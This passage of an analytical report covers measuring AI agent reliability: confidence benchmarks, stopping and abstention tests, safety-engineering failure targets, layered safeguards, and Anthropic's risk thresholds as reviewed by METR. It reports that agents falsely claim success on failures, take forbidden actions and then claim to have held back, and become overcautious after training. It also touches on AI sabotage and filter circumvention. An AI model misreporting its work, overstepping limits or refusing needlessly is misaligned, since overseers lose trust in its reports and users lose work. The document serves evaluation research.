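More accurate agents were no better at ranking their answers by confidence. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to qualify for a combined success rate of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence values and qualified only by sending every case to a person. These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, so no agent in the study could have reached a combined rate above 90%.

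Other signals and tasks give better results. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 on a multiple-choice exam. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted the success of two small coding models from their internal activity, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The best result is from *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), in which a system made 69% of its decisions without help. Of those 251 decisions, 250 were valid, although the system's confidence was not well calibrated. The proposal needs this level of performance, but 251 decisions with one failure are too few to demonstrate a 99% success rate.

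Developers may be improving the less useful of the two properties, since Princeton found progress in calibration but not in discrimination.

### Stopping when the evidence says to stop

An agent may also carry on after finding a clear reason to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, where each analysis is valid only if an earlier check has passed. For example, a study of variation in a product is worthless if the measuring gauge is too imprecise. At each decision point, the agent must choose whether to continue, switch to another analysis or stop. Peng and colleagues vary the data so that the right choice changes at the same point in the workflow.

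At these matched points, 13 agents continued correctly 92% of the time but stopped or diverted correctly 19% of the time. The table shows first attempts under the normal instructions and under instructions stating that a justified stop counts as completing the task. Its figures for continuing are lower because they cover all such decisions, not just the matched ones.

| Agent | Stopped or diverted correctly | With permission to stop | Continued correctly | With permission to stop |
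|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 38% | 81% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 27% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 25% | 82% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 42% | 79% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21% | 29% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 27% | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 19% | 82% | 81% |
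| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 13% | 27% | 77% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 10% | 17% | 77% | 78% |

Many of the errors came after the agent had correctly reported the result that should have stopped it. It took the right course in only 71 of 272 such decisions. Agents did even worse on tasks that required a detour, completing the right detour in six of 234 attempts.

The scoring is strict because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or diverted, with a margin from 31% to 61%. That is much lower than the 81% failure rate, but still far too high for unsupervised work.

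Instructions also strongly affect whether models stop when they should. Permission to stop helped GPT-6 Astra most, but made it more likely to stop when it should have continued. In a separate test, stating the rules about prerequisites raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of correct stops and diversions by 25 points with almost no loss on decisions to continue, while Astra lost 42 points on those decisions. On 16 genetics tasks whose instructions explained what a failed check meant, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions.

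Agents also often fail to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential details from software and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. A language model played the person answering. With all the details, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. It asked for 61% of the missing details, while GPT-5.4 asked for 23%. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its success rate, so the weakness may be fixable.

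### An agent that declines everything

An agent can avoid all mistakes by handing over every task, so any claim about its error rate must also state its coverage, the share of tasks it attempts. A penalty for failures doesn't solve this problem on its own. With a threshold of 99%, the agent in the worked example earns 693 points for its successes and loses 99 points for each of its 7 failures, so it scores zero, the same as an agent that declines everything. Its average success rate on the tasks it attempts is 99%, but under the rule it should attempt only tasks whose individual chance of success is above 99%. It would score higher if it also handed over the tasks below that threshold.

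*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both right, so always refusing scores zero and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

Training can make an agent too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of AI for robots, reports that training stopped one small model from carrying on when it needed a person's help, but the share of cases it handed over unnecessarily rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

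### Warnings that come too late

Handing over a task helps only if the agent does so before causing damage. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 115 runs across the benchmark, agents took the forbidden action or gave the unjustified answer, then claimed to have held back. Models were hardly more careful when a mistake could change something, declining 63% of tasks that involved an action and 62% of those that asked only for information.

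A shop can avoid some of this harm by holding every refund until the agent has reported its confidence and, where necessary, a person has approved it. If the work can't wait, the agent must decide before starting whether to take it on. Kaddour and colleagues found that predictions made at that stage had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64, though this was slightly better than the models' ordinary reviews of finished fixes.

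### Failures reported as successes

If an agent believes that a failed task has succeeded, it has no reason to hand the task over. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that explicitly report when they have finished. On tasks in everyday apps, 75.8% of their failures came with a false claim of success. At that rate, an agent that relied on its own reports could hand over only about 48 of 200 failures, far short of the 193 it needs to catch.

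Asking another agent to check the work helps less than one might expect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge finished code, half of which was wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct code.

Undetected mistakes also spoil later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 software requests, each starting from the code the previous one had left. A request failed about twice as often when it started from broken code. Even very limited outside checking has some value. When an outside test told the agents that a request had failed, without explaining why, and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

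### When the work changes

A cut-off that worked in testing can fail when the tasks change. Suppose the agent in the example starts receiving harder tasks, and would fail 400 in 1,000 if it attempted them all, up from 200. Even if it still hands over 96.5% of the tasks it would fail and the same share as before of those it would complete, its error rate on attempted tasks rises from 1% to 2.6%.

Unfamiliar failures are worse because the agent's confidence may not reveal them. If a new returns policy makes 50 of the agent's 693 correct refunds wrong without lowering its confidence, the error rate rises to 8%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new tests after any material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of cases it handles. A shop could also have people check a random sample of the refunds the agent decides itself, because checking only the ones it hands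 over would never uncover these mistakes.

### When abstention can replace a high success rate

Abstention can replace a high success rate when a mistake can still be stopped before it takes effect and a competent person has time to take over. Testers also have to show that the agent meets the required rate on the tasks it keeps, and that it keeps enough of them to be worth using. Showing a 99% success rate takes at least 299 attempts without a failure, so an agent that attempts 70% of its tasks needs a test of about 430. Testers must choose the confidence cut-off beforehand on other tasks, as Chatrath and colleagues did, because a cut-off chosen to suit the test results would look better than it is.

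A shop's refunds could meet these conditions. Work could not meet them if it needs an immediate response, takes irreversible steps, has nobody to take over, or produces failures that nobody can recognise until much later, so the agent itself has to succeed often enough. Also, on the professional tasks that researchers have tested, most agents' confidence still predicts success much too poorly for them to reach 99% on the tasks they attempt while attempting a useful share of them.

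An agent's success rate on the tasks it keeps also doesn't show how much it can do. The agent in the example completes 69.3% of all the tasks by itself, less than the 80% it would complete if it attempted them all. Its owner can trust it more with the tasks it keeps, but it hasn't become any better at the others. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous system to know when to consult a human. That may make the system safer to use, but if a scale counted those consultations as successes, a system that passed most of its work to people would get a high level.

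## Reliability targets set by the harm of failure

An AI system that matches a person's success rate, or hands over its doubtful cases, still fails sometimes, and neither standard limits the harm those failures may do. Engineers who build chemical plants, railways and aircraft first decide how often an accident of a given severity may happen, then work out how reliable each part must be. Their thresholds therefore have a justification, which most cut-offs on AGI scales lack.

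### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of acceptable rates of dangerous failure. An emergency shutdown system may have to act once a year or less, so engineers count its failures per demand. A control system that works continuously could cause an accident at any moment, so they count its failures per hour. The table's per-demand figures come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, which covers a related standard for machinery, lists the same hourly figures for SIL 1 to SIL 3.

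| Level | Failures when used on demand | Failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

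Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor gets dangerously high once a year, and its owner will accept at most one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most 1 of 5,000 demands, which is within SIL 3. One explosion in 5,000 years is one in about 44 million hours, which is also within SIL 3 on the hourly scale. The two scales match only for systems that have to act about once a year, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours.

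Pilz applies the hourly figures to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For software, IEC 61508 recommends development and testing practices that become stricter at each level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what developers show by following these practices. Software developed to SIL 3 may therefore fail more often than the SIL 3 figures allow.

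### Failure classes in aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft failures by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, gives an acceptable probability for each class, averaged over flight hours:

| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
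| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains why each failure condition may occur at most once in a billion hours. All of an aircraft's systems together may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failure conditions could each cause one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that, under this limit, a given condition has a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They did not think this limit unreasonably strict, given how many critical systems an aircraft has.

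The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability of one is acceptably low, because the inputs to such calculations are uncertain. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it relies on careful development, which must be more rigorous when a failure could have worse effects.

The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to do more reviews and tests, and to have more of them checked independently, if a fault could bring down the aircraft than if it would only inconvenience the crew. It sets no failure probability. It also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An aircraft system may therefore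 have a target of one failure in a billion hours even though nobody has shown that its software meets it.

### The same calculation for two AI agents

For an AI agent, the target depends on how much harm people will tolerate, how often they use the agent and how often its failures do harm:

highest acceptable failure rate = harms tolerated per year ÷ (tasks per year × share of failures that cause the harm)

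The table compares a shop's refund agent with a hospital agent that uses the same model to set drug doses.

| | Refunds | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm | a loss of $50 | a serious injury |
| Harm tolerated | 100 losses a year | 1 injury in 100 years |
| Failures that cause the harm | all | 1 in 100 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
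| Required success rate | 99% | 99.999% |

A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time would be reliable enough for the refunds but would fail 100 times too often for the doses. The required rate depends on the use, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

The target also depends on how widely the system is used. If 100 hospitals adopted the dosing agent and still wanted at most one injury in a century between them, it could fail at most once in 10 million doses. To limit the total harm, an AI company whose model does the same job for thousands of customers would need a much stricter target than any one customer would.

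The dosing target also shows why a failure rate should be stated with its unit. One failure in 100,000 tasks looks like the strict end of SIL 4, but the agent sets 100,000 doses a year, so it would average one mistake a year. If every wrong dose counts as a dangerous failure, that rate is too high even for SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

The formula can't determine how much harm is tolerable, but existing practice is one guide. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. In 2011, they added that when nobody can show that a system meets a strict requirement, society may choose to accept a weaker one, but should treat that choice as a political decision about risk.

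### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

To show with 95% confidence that the dosing agent meets its target, testers need about 300,000 doses without a failure, which is three years of doses at the hospital. An aircraft system's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far harder to test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. At the FAA's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, the average wait with one copy would be about 114,000 years. But a single failure shows little about the rate. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that a system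 meets the FAA's limit, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years with one copy.

Littlewood and Strigini got a similar result by asking what a good record says about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of running a billion more.

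Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. In some larger systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A development method's past success also gives limited assurance. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in a row and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be reliable enough.

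AI agents are much easier to copy than aircraft, and a million copies could complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but pointed out that the simulation and the checker then become the main sources of doubt. If a simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in 10 million hours and always causes a catastrophic failure, an agent could pass the whole test and still fail 100 times as often as the FAA's limit allows.

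Testing can show that a system meets some strict targets. To show that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which may take little time if each one is short. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

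### Failures that return with the same conditions

Software doesn't wear out, which is the main objection to giving it a failure rate. A faulty program fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger the fault. Butler and Finelli agree, but note that a program in use still has a failure rate because it meets those conditions more or less at random. That rate holds only for the mix of situations the program meets.

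AI models also vary from run to run, but a gap in training or a misread rule can still cause the same mistake every time a certain case comes up. Suppose the dosing agent is always wrong for patients with a rare kidney disease and always right for everyone else. In the hospital that tested it, these patients receive one dose in 100,000, so the agent just meets its target. In a kidney clinic where they receive one dose in 50, it fails 2,000 times as often.

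Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. Engineers can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and then trust it under normal traffic. Software has no general equivalent of this test, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. A repair may also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, so earlier results are weak evidence of the repaired version's reliability, and it too has to run for a long time before its reliability is known.

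Some safety engineers therefore reject failure probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because deciding which development practices give better assurance already requires judging how likely accidents are. Their position is stronger if testers state which conditions and version a rate applies to. The kidney clinic can't use the hospital's 99.999% figure, but it can run its own test.

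### Machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting these ideas to AI. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA considers existing safety requirements for aircraft systems still valid for AI, provided that new ways of showing compliance are developed. Developers must meet more objectives, or meet them with more independent checking, when a failure would do more harm. They must define the conditions in which the system will operate, test its robustness and, in more critical uses, monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions. This addresses the kidney clinic's problem. If uncertainty about the system leaves too much risk, they must add a separate layer of protection.

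EASA proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal at first limits how critical an AI system's job may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in service. The ban on learning in service keeps test results relevant, because the system in use stays the same as the one that passed. Companies may still update a model, but only through a controlled and documented process.

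In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its guidance, extending it to reinforcement learning and to operations without a human present. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their work may be. A system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, except where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects. Previous rules accounted for the harm a system could do when it failed but not for the accidents it might prevent.

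Practical methods are still incomplete. In 2024, EASA was counting partly on a standard that a joint group from the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was preparing, and was following the work of the international ISO/IEC committee on AI. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have objectives but no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals before 2035 for systems that act under human oversight, and none before 2050 for those whose decisions people can't override.

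EASA classifies an AI system's authority to act separately from the harm its failure could do. The same distinction would suit AI agents in other fields. An agent that issues refunds and one that sets drug doses might both act without approval, yet need very different success rates. In the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, the required success rate *T* could then be 99% for the refund agent and 99.999% for the dosing agent, instead of one number for every agent at the same level of autonomy.

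In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) also covers AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody independently verifies all of its output, but it must meet a standard that matches the risk if people rely on unverified output in safety-related work. A coding agent could therefore face a lower standard when engineers fully test its work than when its code goes straight into use.

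### Protective layers

That rule reflects the usual way to handle an unreliable part, which is to add a second layer that catches its failures. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose the dosing agent gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, and a pharmacist who checks every dose misses one mistake in 100. A wrong dose then reaches a patient once in 100,000 doses, which meets the hospital's target.

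This also makes testing far easier. The hospital could test the agent on about 3,000 doses and the pharmacist on about 300 planted mistakes, and check that neither makes an error. Testing the two together would take 300,000 doses.

Process engineers combine safeguards in the same way. In an example from ABB, the likelihood of a fire after a distillation column ruptures is one in a million with ordinary safeguards, including a relief valve. Adding a safety system that fails once in every 100 times it is needed reduces the likelihood to one in 100 million. The FAA bans designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so designers must also provide more than one safeguard.

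The second layer can be much simpler than the first. An infusion pump might refuse any dose above a fixed limit, whatever the agent requests. Littlewood and Strigini see particular promise in pairing a complex system with one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. If engineers are 99% sure that the pump's limit works perfectly, and the agent requests a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 doses, the chance of an overdose reaching a patient is at most one in 100,000 per dose. But the limit would not stop a dose that is too low, or a normal dose for the wrong patient.

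### When layers fail together

Multiplying failure rates underestimates the risk if the same cause can defeat several layers. Suppose that 10% of the dosing agent's mistakes come from an outdated weight in the patient's record, and the pharmacist checks the dose against the same record. The pharmacist misses all of those mistakes and 1% of the others, or about 11% in total. Wrong doses then reach patients 11 times as often as the target allows, and the hospital can expect a serious injury about every nine years instead of once in a century.

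Separately written programs also share mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that run once a second and vote on every result, with each program failing once in a million runs. The group would fail about once in 100 million hours if the failures were independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they were not. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed on the same ones far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke. Several versions together were still more reliable than one, but by much less than if their failures had been independent.

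A second AI model that checks the first has the same weakness, especially if both have similar training or read the same faulty record. A human check may be no more independent. EASA warns that people can trust an AI system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pharmacist who sees 999 correct doses for every wrong one may stop looking closely. A layer can also fail unnoticed, for example if someone forgets to turn an alarm back on after switching it off. The FAA tells aircraft designers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical.

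Testers can easily miss this dependence between failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide only about once in several billion hours. If they actually coincided once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no coincidence, even though the system was hundreds of times less reliable than its designers believed.

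The hospital has the same difficulty, because deliberate mistakes show how well the pharmacist catches errors that testers thought of, not the ones the agent makes. To show that the pharmacist catches 99% of the agent's own errors, the hospital needs to see about 300 of them caught without a miss. An agent that fails once in 1,000 doses takes about 300,000 doses to make that many, so this test is as long as the one the second layer was supposed to avoid. The hospital therefore has to make the layers different by design, for example by having the pharmacist weigh the patient instead of reading the record.

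## Thresholds for warning of danger and thresholds for release

An AI system that sets drug doses does harm when it fails, but the harm from an ability like breaking into computer networks comes from success, so even a success rate too low for a useful product can be alarming. Suppose an agent breaks into a copy of a company's network in 5 of 100 attempts. A criminal who can run it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the company's security team ran the agent once on each software update and treated the update as safe when the agent found no way in, the team would miss 19 out of 20 weaknesses.

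### The cost of each mistake

People can act on a claim that is false, which is a false alarm, or ignore one that is true, which is a miss. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm) on average, and ignoring it costs *p* × *C*(miss). Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*(false alarm) ÷ (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

Acting on a warning about the break-in agent might mean delaying its release to add safeguards. If a needless delay costs $1 million and an ignored danger costs $99 million, the developer should delay once the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. Acting on the claim that the agent is ready to check updates means relying on it to do so. If relying on an unready agent costs $90,000 and shelving a ready one costs $10,000, the security team should wait until it is more than 90% sure the agent is ready.

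These percentages are probabilities that a claim is true, not success rates, but they determine which end of the range of plausible success rates matters. After five successes in 100 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%, and equally confident that it is above about 2%. A developer who wants to rule out danger has to plan for 10%, while a buyer who wants to depend on the agent can count on only 2%.

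The two purposes therefore call for different tests:

| | Ruling out danger | Showing readiness for use |
|---|---|---|
| What the test must provide | an upper bound on ability | a lower bound on reliability |
| Settings | the best prompts, tools and budget that a determined attacker might find | the settings that customers will use |
| Attempts | many, and a single success matters | each one counts, including the failures |
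| Cut-off | low | high |

Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that work best for a model. Testers who do too little of it can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, but if they do more than customers would, they can judge a product ready for release when it isn't.

Ruling out danger also takes many attempts. If testers see no successes in 100 attempts, they can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, an attacker who also makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker's chance is the same for any number of attempts, provided the testers make equally many. To limit that chance to 10%, testers need to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and every one must fail.

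### Cut-offs in Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they would consider dangerous and their plans for dealing with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets these thresholds:

| Ability | Cut-off | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to cause mass harm | "significantly help" | filters, access controls and continual testing for ways around them |
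| Standing in for scarce experts in such work | a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred specialists | similar protections for more kinds of request, and policy proposals |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets | it is "plausible" that they could make a later catastrophe much more likely | public reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
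| Automating AI research | models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles | ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and outside review |

None of these thresholds includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a way to combine attempts. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

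Most of the wording fits the asymmetry. It is about what a model *could* do, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and such an argument needs an upper bound.

By contrast, replacing every researcher requires reliable work across a whole profession. A model that did 90% of the work and failed at the rest would not qualify, although it might already have sped up research considerably. In May, METR (2026) made a similar objection to Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models, arguing that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

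The doubling rule covers that possibility. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

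Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of normal improvement in one year.

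*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model that gives equal weight to researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Progress on algorithms at two to three times the old pace then needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra guesses that it needs about ten times as much, because good ideas get harder to find. By this reasoning, a survey in which staff reported doubled productivity would suggest that progress was well short of double its old pace.

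### What system cards report

The system card for Claude Opus 5, its developer's report on the model, includes AI research tasks and gives a score for each that a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. METR notes that testers can count an agent as passing if it beats that score. This sets a pass mark for one attempt, but testers still have to decide how many attempts the agent gets and how many tasks it must pass.

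Later cards also include estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the Opus 5.5 card's estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier rate and a Haiku model card's estimate of about 1.7 times. The policy sets a clear cut-off at a factor of two. But the estimates describe how fast a series of models is improving, so repeated attempts by one model could not settle whether Anthropic has reached that cut-off.

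The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic also did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

### Showing that safeguards are reliable

Before a dangerous model is released, its safeguards also need a lower bound on their reliability. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests to use the break-in agent for crime. Each attempt then has a 0.05% chance of getting past the filter and succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 2.5%, assuming the filter's failures are independent. An attacker who finds a trick that gets past the filter every time has a 92% chance over 50 attempts, the same as with no filter.

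To address this, Anthropic's policy calls for a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". Anthropic also aims to make its own staff better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

### From automatic pauses to overall judgement

Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to have a more definite consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied each level of ability to required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. A previous version of the policy also built in a vague safety margin by allowing deployment under the existing protections if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

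In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a shift from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. Anthropic reasoned in part that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead and has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the research threshold. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

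The decision rule supports some of this flexibility. A pause is expensive, so it makes sense only when the danger is fairly likely. Keeping better logs costs much less and can be worthwhile at a lower probability. But a cheap precaution may also prevent less. In the $99 million example, if added safeguards prevented only a tenth of the loss and a needless delay still cost $1 million, the developer should act only once the probability reached about 9%, instead of 1%.

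Judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed cut-off. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and plans to have outside experts review its reports.

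### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed check of this kind covers October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and AI use. The team did not test the unreleased models itself.

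Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but were very unsure of that figure.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives the estimates:

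| Analysis of benchmark scores | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Brinsa adds that if Anthropic's progress was relatively slow earlier, the comparison may exaggerate the recent speed-up.

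METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

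METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded in November that the models had crossed the threshold.

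With a cut-off of 2, an estimate of 1.97 counts as "no", although the uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.03 gap. The decision rule avoids this problem. If the upper half of METR's main confidence interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. On benchmark evidence alone, it would then make sense to treat the threshold as crossed if a miss were more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for a warning about catastrophic risk.

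### Meeting a threshold by expectation

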